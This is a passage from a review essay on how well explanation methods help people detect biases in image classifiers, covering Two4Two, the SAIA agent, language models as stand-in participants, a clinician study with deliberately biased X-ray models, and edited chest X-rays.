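Cardozo and colleagues presented their result as a reply to the 2022 study in which blinded participants rarely rejected biased classifiers. They argue that explanations often contain plenty of information about an unknown bias, but in a form people can't perceive.

Cardozo and colleagues' best evidence comes from pictures that have no artefact and belong to a class that never had one in training. A perfect heat map would highlight the shape in such a picture, whether or not the classifier was biased. When they simulated perfect heat maps for dSprites, the second model scored 0.49 on these pictures, as expected. With real heat maps, it scored between 0.59 and 0.69 on dSprites and at least 0.98 on 3dshapes. The real maps therefore contained information about whether a classifier was biased, even when there was no artefact to highlight.

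Nobody knows what the second model detects in the heat maps. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a planted bias can change how a network processes unrelated classes. But the two groups of classifiers also learned from different images, and this alone might leave a trace in their heat maps. A third group, trained on images with the artefact scattered at random over all classes, would help to separate these explanations, because those classifiers would have seen the artefact without any reason to rely on it. If the second model labelled them "biased" too, it would be detecting exposure to the artefact instead of reliance on it.

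The scores do show that these explanations contain something useful. They also reveal a weakness in the similarity measures that the 2022 study used in its computer tests. Heat maps of pure noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996 on those measures, almost the same as perfect heat maps (0.990 to 1.000), while the EDS was 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for perfect heat maps.

But the result doesn't contradict what the 2022 study found about people. The second model had learned from 140 correctly labelled classifiers, all with the same artefact, whereas a blinded participant judges an unfamiliar classifier without knowing what a biased one looks like. Training the second model on squares and stripes, then testing it on noise, would imitate a blinded participant more closely.

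The claim that people can't perceive the information is plausible but untested, because the paper reports no experiment with people. Integrated Gradients gave near-perfect scores on 3dshapes, yet participants in the study with the black border could only guess when they used it. That study had different images and a different task, though, and its participants hadn't practised on labelled explanations. Researchers could show people a few dozen heat maps marked "biased" or "clean" and then test them on new ones. If they improved, the problem would be a lack of training rather than an inability to perceive the information.

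EDS is of little use for finding a bias in practice. Anyone who can train 100 classifiers with a particular artefact already knows about it, and can simply add it to some pictures and see whether the predictions change.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an agent called SAIA, a language model that can write and run code. SAIA can send any picture to a classifier and read the score, look up the photographs that score highest, generate new pictures from a description, and edit existing ones. For a classifier that recognises suits, for example, it might compare the scores for black suits and suits of other colours, then for men and women wearing suits.

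SAIA has to test each conclusion it reaches. A separate language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, SAIA studies the pictures with unexpected scores and starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds. The limit is ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total.

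SAIA therefore replaces both the explanation and the person reading it. Its success can show that software can find a bias, but not whether a heat map or a counterfactual would help a person find it.

To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 recognition systems with 18 kinds of reliance, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. They didn't train these systems on biased images. Each one combines two existing networks, a detector for the object and a detector for the attribute. A bird detector that relies on beaches works like this:

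- If the picture contains no bird, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
- If there is a bird on a beach, the score is the bird detector's own score.
- If there is a bird somewhere else, the score is (1 − α) times the bird detector's score.

The number α sets the strength of the reliance. The paper's wording is confusing because it describes α as the factor that multiplies the score but says that higher values mean stronger reliance, and multiplying by 0.9 would hardly change a score. The researchers' poster gives the formula with 1 − α, which also fits the results, since the biases were easier to find at α = 0.9 than at 0.5.

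With α = 0.9, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach scores only 0.08 elsewhere, no more than a picture without a bird might get. At α = 0.5, the same bird would still score 0.4. The bias at α = 0.9 is much stronger than the colour bias in Two4Two, which mostly matters for borderline animals.

Researchers who build the reliance in by hand don't have to measure it. But the answer key for each system lists only the attribute they added, and the underlying detectors may have other biases. If the bird detector works better in daylight and SAIA reports this, the benchmark will count a correct discovery as a mistake.

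### How well SAIA did

The researchers compared SAIA with a method that describes the highest-scoring pictures without experimenting, and with an agent that experiments but doesn't check its conclusion. That agent follows an earlier system, MAIA. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* that MAIA described artificial neurons with known behaviour about as well as human experts did. The researchers also compared SAIA with the best answer from ten MAIA-style agents run separately.

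SAIA's conclusions predicted the scores of new pictures better than the conclusions of all three alternatives did, and they improved from round to round. This measure favours SAIA somewhat, because the agent revises its answer until it passes a very similar test. Choosing among ten agents partly controls for this, since the researchers picked the best one by the same measure.

They also tested SAIA on ten systems with two built-in attributes. Five required both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. The other five gave a high score if either was present.

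| Rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both required | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either sufficient | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either sufficient | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five systems that required both and in one of the five where either was enough. With so few systems, the difference could be due to chance.

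The researchers suggest that SAIA did poorly on the second type because it stopped after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, because it found neither attribute in the other three. An either-or rule is hard to detect by changing one thing at a time. If a wooden bench is on a beach, moving it to a city doesn't change the detector's response, and neither does changing the wood to metal. SAIA concluded that the bench detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is similar to the actual rule but doesn't clearly name either attribute.

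SAIA's expectations also seem to affect its results. It did worse on systems with atypical biases, such as a detector that responds to ties mainly when women wear them. Its image generator had a similar bias and almost always produced a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. So photographs of familiar things cause some of the same problems for agents as for people, and invented animals might be a fairer test for both.

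However, SAIA can recover when a tool fails. When the researchers replaced half of its image requests with blank ones, it detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either changed its approach or ignored the wrong images.

The benchmark has no unbiased systems, so it can't show how often SAIA would report a bias that isn't there. Adding a few dozen would make it possible to measure how often this happens. SAIA's instructions tell it to reveal biases, list several types to look for, and give the example of a surfboard detector biased toward beach scenes. SAIA is therefore like a participant in the human studies who is told about possible biases and never sees a normal classifier.

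### Newer agents and simpler pipelines

SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer language models have long surpassed, so its scores are better treated as a minimum for what agents can do now. Rerunning SAIA on all 130 systems would cost at most $390 at the published price, although a newer model may cost more per run.

A better language model would probably help, but letting it design its own experiments may not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual parts of a language model do. An agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as the same model given a fixed set of results to interpret, despite making an average of 14 tool calls for each part.

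The choice of experiments matters in some settings. *ProbeAudit* (2026) planted two shortcuts of varying strength in classifiers of handwritten digits and let software choose up to four tests, such as removing a shortcut or making it random. Software that chose the test most likely to distinguish between the possible explanations scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Random choices scored 0.87. Choosing the test with the highest expected accuracy scored 0.78, so a poor rule for choosing experiments can do worse than choosing at random.

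Some recent tools have no agent at all. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, automate something close to what people do with a prediction grid. Their software captions every picture in a collection, lists the things that the captions mention, and checks which of them are unusually common among the pictures that a model ranks highest. It recovered planted biases, including one that involved greyscale pictures. The captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioning model makes mistakes equally often in both sets of pictures, then on average

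observed difference = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

so errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as the captions are better than guesswork.

Like the grid, this method can't separate an attribute that the classifier uses from one that merely tends to appear with it, as round blocks do with outstretched legs. To tell them apart, someone still has to change one attribute and measure the effect. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes such a step for text classifiers. A language model proposes suspicious patterns, statistical tests keep those linked to the label, and the software then edits each remaining pattern out of some texts to see whether the prediction changes. For one classifier, 9 of the 10 patterns passed this last check, but only 6 did for another trained on the same texts.

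### Letting a language model mark the answers

When agents or people answer in their own words, a person or model has to compare each answer with the correct one. For SAIA, GPT-4 received the true description of a system and two answers, one from SAIA and one from a competitor, and chose the closer match. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's answer in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the competitor.

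That is a modest lead over the 50% we would expect from equally good answers, and it doesn't measure how often SAIA was right. If SAIA's answer is "outdoor scenes", the competitor's is "large birds" and the truth is "beaches", the judge will probably choose SAIA's, though neither is correct. Marking each answer separately as right, partly right or wrong would be more informative.

Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 match each of their agent's answers to one of the descriptions that human researchers had published. One task had only two descriptions, so a random choice would be right about half the time.

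They also found problems with the answer key. Researchers had described one part of a language model as attending to the previous word, but in a check of 150 texts, the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. A judge that grades against the published description would mark a more accurate answer as wrong. Planted biases reduce this problem but don't remove it, as the doubtful status of block shape in Two4Two shows.

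Haklay and colleagues also saw signs that the language model had memorized published findings in at least one task and could infer others from superficial clues. Two4Two has been public since 2021, and its papers name the relevant attributes. A language model may therefore give the right answers about Peeky and Stretchy because those papers were in its training data, so a new test should use new names and a new combination of biases.

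For a bias-discovery task with open-ended answers, an AI judge could record, for each attribute, whether the participant called it relevant, called it irrelevant or didn't mention it. This is simpler than choosing the better of two descriptions, and the judge doesn't need to know which explanation the participant saw. Two people should also mark a sample of the answers. If the judge agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, it can reasonably mark the rest.

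### Language models as stand-in participants

The most direct substitute for a participant is a language model given the same material and questions. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models that can also read images, using adapted versions of five published studies of explanations. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, but didn't expect the scores themselves to match.

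The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.88. Results varied a lot between studies. Claude 4.8 Opus reproduced the human order exactly in two of them, but scored −0.5 in another where participants improved a classifier by editing its training data.

These correlations look more precise than they are, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random order has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly and a one in two chance of correlating positively with it. The agreement is still better than chance. In a study of teaching, for example, 8 of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, though similar models may share errors.

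No participant in the five studies had to discover a bias in an image classifier. Where participants had seen the importance of each feature, the models received it as numbers in text. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a language model responds to a heat map the way a person does.

Kenny and colleagues also give a condition under which a stand-in must rank two explanations correctly. Let the error be the model's average score minus the human average for the same explanation. The order is safe if

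|error for A − error for B| < |human average for A − human average for B|

In the main Two4Two study, people scored 3.7 points higher with counterfactuals than with the prediction grid. A model or agent that overestimated both scores by 10 points would still rank the two methods correctly, but one that overestimated the grid score by 10 points and the counterfactual score by 5 would reverse the order. People scored almost 49 points lower with concept explanations than with the grid, so a model or agent could make much larger errors and still rank those two correctly.

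Yet even that large gap might disappear with simulated participants. Many of the human participants expected the highlighting to be complete and consistent, but a language model that has read about coarse heat maps may not. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions earlier work in which simulated participants reproduced classic experiments but showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", answering more accurately than real people. In a bias-discovery task, such participants would make a confusing explanation look clear.

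### When a substitute is enough

Researchers don't need participants to find out whether a particular classifier has a bias. An agent can look for possible biases, and changing one attribute at a time can confirm them. Participants matter when researchers claim that an explanation helps people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) makes the general point that researchers have to show that simulated participants match real ones before drawing conclusions about people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses language models to test how easy a model is to interpret, acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests reflect what humans can interpret.

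Substitutes are most useful for deciding what to test on people. A group with 20 versions of a new heat map can't afford 20 studies. If several strong second models all score close to 0.5 on one version's explanations, people are unlikely to do better with it, and the group can drop it. A high score only qualifies a version for the next round, in which stand-in participants could compare the remaining versions using the prediction grid. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 responses per model and trying models from different families. If the models disagree or the scores differ by only a few points, the group shouldn't use the ranking to choose which versions go forward.

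Only a study with people can show whether an explanation misleads them, whether they overlook a subtle bias without a warning, or whether a small average advantage is real. Two4Two is a good way to check a model or agent as a stand-in before relying on it further, because the human results for each attribute are known. Researchers could rename the animals, keep the pictures and the classifier, and see whether the stand-in makes the same mistakes as the participants, such as missing the colour bias with the grid. A stand-in that gets nearly everything right would be a poor model of the participants, though it may be an excellent bias detector.

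## What a result on synthetic images says about real ones

A study with invented animals such as Peekies and Stretchies is worth doing only if it tells us how people would do with photographs and scans. Sixt and colleagues believe it does. They built Two4Two to reproduce, in abstract form, difficulties found in real images, such as attributes that occupy the same pixels. They concede that the abstraction loses some properties of photographs, but they expect a method that does poorly on Two4Two to do poorly on natural images with overlapping attributes too.

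This claim applies only to failures, and only to images that share the overlap. It is plausible because Two4Two is in most ways the easier test. Its images are clean and have few attributes, and people can learn the classes from a short video. If people can't tell from an explanation whether colour or shape matters in these images, they are unlikely to do better with real ones, which add clutter and shadows.

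### Which failures should carry over

Whether a failure on synthetic images carries over to real ones depends on its cause. One likely reason concept explanations scored below chance on Two4Two is that a highlight can't show whether the classifier uses the blocks' colour or their shape. A highlight on a photo of a tomato has the same limit if the classifier might be using either the tomato's colour or its gloss.

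Other likely causes of the poor result, such as the coarse highlights, came from the method and how it was displayed. Another team could fix these without changing the images, so the result doesn't predict how well sharper and more relevant concepts would work on photographs.

The unfamiliar animals may also have affected the result. Someone who sees highlighted patches on a zebra can think "stripes", but has no everyday word for the distance between a Stretchy's legs and the end of its spine. The same method might work better where viewers already have names for what they see.

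The counterfactuals had a different weakness, which was that faint changes in the background led some people to call the background relevant. Software that alters photographs also has side effects, but their consequences are hard to predict. A slight change of colour is easy to see on a plain background. In a photograph of a forest, viewers might miss it, or the software might alter something more conspicuous.

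We should therefore expect the failure caused by overlap to carry over, and be much less sure about the others.

### One design on three sets of photographs

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and ran the same forward-prediction study on three sets of images, with about 240 people in each analysis. The sets were the huskies and wolves, leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by shape, and kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the foxes, they used a standard network that often confuses the two.

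In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Heat maps appeared only with the pictures they studied, so a map could not give away an answer. Colin and colleagues measured the benefit as

utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without explanations

A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The table shows average accuracy over the three sessions for two of the six heat-map methods, with utility in brackets.

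| Images | No explanation | Grad-CAM | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% (1.34) | 65.6% (1.06) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% (1.10) | 84.8% (1.13) |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 53.7% (0.90) | 60.0% (1.00) |

Grad-CAM was the best of the six methods for huskies and wolves but the worst for foxes. Gradient maps tied for last for huskies and wolves but tied for first for leaves. A researcher who had tested only the husky classifier would have recommended Grad-CAM.

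No method did significantly better on foxes than the condition without explanations. The methods may still help slightly, because an experiment with about 30 people per group, each making 21 predictions, could easily miss a gain of five percentage points.

When Colin and colleagues investigated why the maps failed on foxes, they found that the best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, viewers learn where to look, but not whether the classifier responds to the ears' length, colour or outline. The fox maps were no more complicated than the others. The researchers also tested whether the maps identified the wrong pixels, by removing the most highlighted ones and recording how far the classifier's score fell. This did not explain the failure, and some of the methods that did best on this measure were among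 the least useful to people.

This is the problem of overlapping attributes in photographs, where the claim by Sixt and colleagues should hold, and the result supports it. The support is limited because the failure comes from a single pair of classes. The fox network also probably combines many subtle clues, while the husky classifier follows one simple rule, and a complicated rule is harder to learn from 15 pictures. Testing heat maps on Two4Two could show whether the overlap or the complicated rule explains the failure, since its classifier depends mainly on one attribute and the highlighted regions look much the same for both animals.

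Fel (2024), one of the study's authors, concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

### Concept explanations on photographs

*CRAFT* (2022) applied the same three-part design to a method that extracts concepts automatically. In *VisionLogic* (2025), Geng, Jiang and colleagues used the design with 465 people recruited through Prolific, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. VisionLogic picks out a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's prediction. It then blurs parts of the picture until a feature switches off, and shows viewers the parts that switched it off when blurred. They compared it with CRAFT and with ACE, which groups similar pieces of pictures into concepts.

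| Images | Accuracy without explanations | Utility of ACE | Utility of CRAFT | Utility of VisionLogic | Highest possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 68.2% | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Otters and beavers | 89.0% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 85.7% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

ACE and CRAFT hardly helped anyone, even though the images were natural and the animals familiar. This agrees with the Two4Two result that automatically discovered concepts don't beat plain examples. However, average accuracy with these methods never fell below 55%, whereas people who saw concepts on Two4Two did much worse than guessing. The comparison is rough because the tasks and methods differ, but it suggests that the lack of benefit carries over to natural images and the below-chance accuracy doesn't. Geng and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves,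 so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues list significant gains only over ACE and CRAFT. VisionLogic didn't help with foxes, which at first seems to confirm the earlier result.

But in the fox tests, people without explanations predicted the network correctly 59.9% of the time in the earlier study and 85.7% in Geng and colleagues' study. Perhaps the later study's pictures contained fewer of the network's mistakes, so that recognising the fox was usually enough. The high starting point left little room for improvement. The last column of the table shows the highest possible utility score, which is 1 divided by the accuracy without explanations, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. VisionLogic almost reached this limit for otters and beavers. Utility scores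 are hard to compare across sets of images because the same score can mean a modest benefit in one study and a nearly perfect result in another.

### Why success carries over less well

Even among photographs, a method's success with one classifier poorly predicted its success with another, and the difference between a classifier trained on Two4Two and one in everyday use is larger.

One reason is that the questionnaire listed just five attributes, three of them relevant according to the answer key. With the prediction grid, participants marked as relevant 79% of the relevant attributes and 17% of the irrelevant ones, so almost nine in ten of the attributes they marked were relevant. Suppose a real classifier relies on 3 of 100 plausible attributes and people mark attributes at the same rates. On average, they would find 2.4 of the 3 and wrongly mark about 16 others, so only about one in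 eight of the attributes they marked would be relevant.

In practice nobody would consider all 100, so people would also miss biases they might have recognised on a list. Much of the software for finding biases depends on a similar hint. *Mask of Truth*, which examines classifiers of medical images, points out that such methods often deal with a single type of bias and need someone to know or annotate it beforehand. Biases often differ between datasets, so a list made for one set of scans may not suit another.

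Prior knowledge can also raise or lower people's scores. Someone who has seen many wildlife photographs may suspect sooner than a novice that a wolf classifier relies on snow. But that person may also predict the animal instead of the classifier's output. Colin and colleagues countered this by making sure the network was wrong about half of the husky and wolf pictures, so recognising the animal didn't help. Two4Two's invented animals avoid the problem too, but scores on them can't show whether an expert would do better or worse on real images.

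Some biases also have no obvious visible form. For example, a classifier can use signs of a patient's age in the bones and soft tissue of a chest X-ray. A heat map can highlight those tissues, but it can't show that the classifier is using them as signs of age.

### Clinicians with deliberately biased models

In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested such biases on real X-rays. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They reviewed information about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary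 disease.

Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older, and another tended to predict heart failure in overweight patients. According to The Hospitalist, one group of 226 clinicians saw a heat map with each prediction, and another group of 231 saw only the prediction.

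Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. With heat maps, the drop was 9.1 points, but Healthcare Dive reports that this 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant.

The maps did point to what the biased models used. They highlighted areas of low bone density for the model biased by age, and body fat for the model biased by weight. But a clinician who sees highlighted bone has to work out that it indicates age, recognise that the model is treating age as a sign of pneumonia, and then disregard the prediction. Two4Two's participants only had to mark attributes and could compare 50 pictures at once, whereas each clinician saw only three biased predictions.

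The published figures cover only diagnoses, so they don't show how many clinicians noticed the bias. Some may have spotted the odd highlights and followed the prediction anyway. Asking clinicians afterwards what the model relied on would show whether they missed the bias or noticed it but didn't act on it. Still, the study is good evidence that expertise and a roughly correct heat map don't reliably protect people from a biased model.

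Later research on clinicians hasn't settled which explanations work. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025. They found that heat maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but the effect of heat maps on decisions was less clear. In several studies, example images and concept explanations were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions.

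The favourable result for concepts seems to conflict with Two4Two's, possibly because doctors already have names for many of the patterns in a scan. But Ud Din and colleagues call this research methodologically fragile, so the conflict may not last.

### Confirming a bias without an answer key

Nobody planted the biases in a classifier that is already in use, so researchers have no known correct answers against which to score people's judgments about what it relies on. They can still test a specific suspicion by comparing the classifier's output on pictures with and without the suspected attribute.

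*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* applied an agent called SAIA to two widely used models. One was CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a sentence such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA found that CLIP recognises scientists partly by traditional laboratory settings and teachers partly by classrooms. The other was a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving. SAIA found that this model detected pedestrians more readily near crosswalks and cyclists more readily when seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

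SAIA's usual check with newly generated pictures supported these conclusions, which is better evidence than a plausible interpretation of a heat map. However, the two sets of pictures can differ in more than the intended attribute. For example, an image generator might make pedestrians larger or better lit when they are on crosswalks, and the detector might be responding to size or lighting. Comparing pictures of the same person on the same street with and without a crosswalk would be a stronger test.

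Confirming that a classifier relies on a feature does not show whether that reliance is harmful. A classroom is reasonable evidence that the adult at the front is a teacher, but a car that is worse at detecting people away from crosswalks is dangerous.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used a similar check to collect biases in models that answer questions about pictures. For example, ski poles might lead a model to answer that the person carrying them is skiing. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of its errors to a misleading feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these explanations.

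For each remaining case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer to the question the same. Yang and colleagues kept the case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 biases. More than a third of the explanations that people had accepted failed this test, so a convincing explanation is not enough to establish a bias.

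Some of the 124 surviving cases may still be false positives. Suppose a feature has no effect and a model answers half the questions correctly in both sets. With ten pictures in each set, a gap of at least 30 percentage points in the suspected direction arises by chance about 13% of the time. If the three models' errors were independent, at least one model would show such a gap about 35% of the time. Testing all 124 cases again on a new, larger set of pictures would remove most of the false positives.

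Researchers could score people in the same way. Participants would describe in their own words what a real classifier relies on, and the researchers would test each suggestion with new images. This would show how many suggestions were right, but not how many biases the participants had missed, because nobody would have a complete list of the classifier's biases.

### Editing real scans

Sixt and colleagues called for datasets that are realistic and controllable, and suggested placing rendered objects in real scenes. Another option is generative editing, which changes one attribute of a real picture and should leave the rest as it was.

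Xing, Rasal and colleagues built such an editor, RadCF, in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026). It can redraw a patient's X-ray as if the patient were older or of the other sex, or as if the rays had passed through the chest in the opposite direction. Radiologists call that direction the view, and it often depends on whether the patient can stand.

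To test whether the editor can expose a bias, Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They selected the training X-rays so that the view was linked to effusion at ten strengths. At the weakest, 9.9% of the X-rays with one view and 17.9% of those with the other showed effusion. At the strongest, 0.6% and 81.0% did.

They then changed the view in each test image and counted how often the classifier's answer about effusion changed. The rate rose from 11% at the weakest level to 47% at the strongest. This was hard to detect from the usual measure of performance, the AUC, which stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with effusion than to a random one without.

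The 11% doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier at the weakest level was heavily biased. Like the flip rate for the background in Two4Two, it probably includes borderline images that almost any change would flip. The view also carried a little information at that level. The increase from 11% to 47% is more informative because the same editor produced the images at every level, so its side effects are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

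Xing and colleagues also reduced the reliance by adding copies of the training images that were edited to show the other view. At the strongest level of bias, the rate fell from 59.3% to 11.5%. A study with people could count both hits and false alarms on realistic scans by using two such classifiers, one that relies heavily on the view and one that hardly does.

As with the edited celebrity portraits, an edit may change more than it should. Xing and colleagues checked for this with additional classifiers. After they edited the view, the classifiers detected the new view in 99.6% of images, but the prediction for effusion matched the original in only 72.6%.

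If the edit added or removed fluid, the classifier should change its answer, and the test would wrongly count that change as a bias. Much of the mismatch is probably error by the checking classifiers, because the effusion reading matched in only 82.7% of images after an edit of age. The additional ten percentage points might be a side effect of the edit, or they might arise because the researchers used a separate effusion classifier for each view.

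The results of such checks depend heavily on which classifier is used. When Xing and colleagues edited the effusion itself, the share of edits counted as successful ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six public classifiers given the same images, but the ranking of editing methods hardly changed. Edited scans are therefore better suited to comparing classifiers or methods than to measuring exactly how much one classifier relies on an attribute.

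Participants would see the same side effects. If changing the view also changes the heart's outline, a participant who says the classifier relies on the heart may be wrong, even though the heart does look different in the images. A researcher could reduce this risk by asking radiologists to look for unintended changes and by leaving the affected attributes out of the questionnaire.

### Matching the images to the claim

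No kind of image suits every purpose, so the choice should follow from what the researcher wants to show.

| Test images | What the experimenter can know | Claim that a result can support | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, such as Two4Two | The classifier's reliance on every attribute that the program can set | An explanation helps people find particular attributes or misleads them about others. A failure caused by overlap will probably recur on natural images with the same overlap. | People would find unlisted biases in photographs. |
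| Semi-synthetic, with an added artefact or background | Reliance on the part that the experimenter added | People can detect this kind of artefact in a realistic picture, given the hints that the study provided. | People would detect other kinds of bias, or are right about the rest of the picture. |
| Edited photographs or scans | Approximate reliance on the edited attribute, subject to side effects | One classifier relies on the attribute more than another does. With a suitable pair of classifiers, people can tell which is which. | The classifier relies on the attribute by an exact amount. |
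| Natural photographs or scans | The classifier's outputs, and any biases confirmed one at a time | An explanation helps people predict this classifier or make better decisions with it. | People have found everything that the classifier relies on. |
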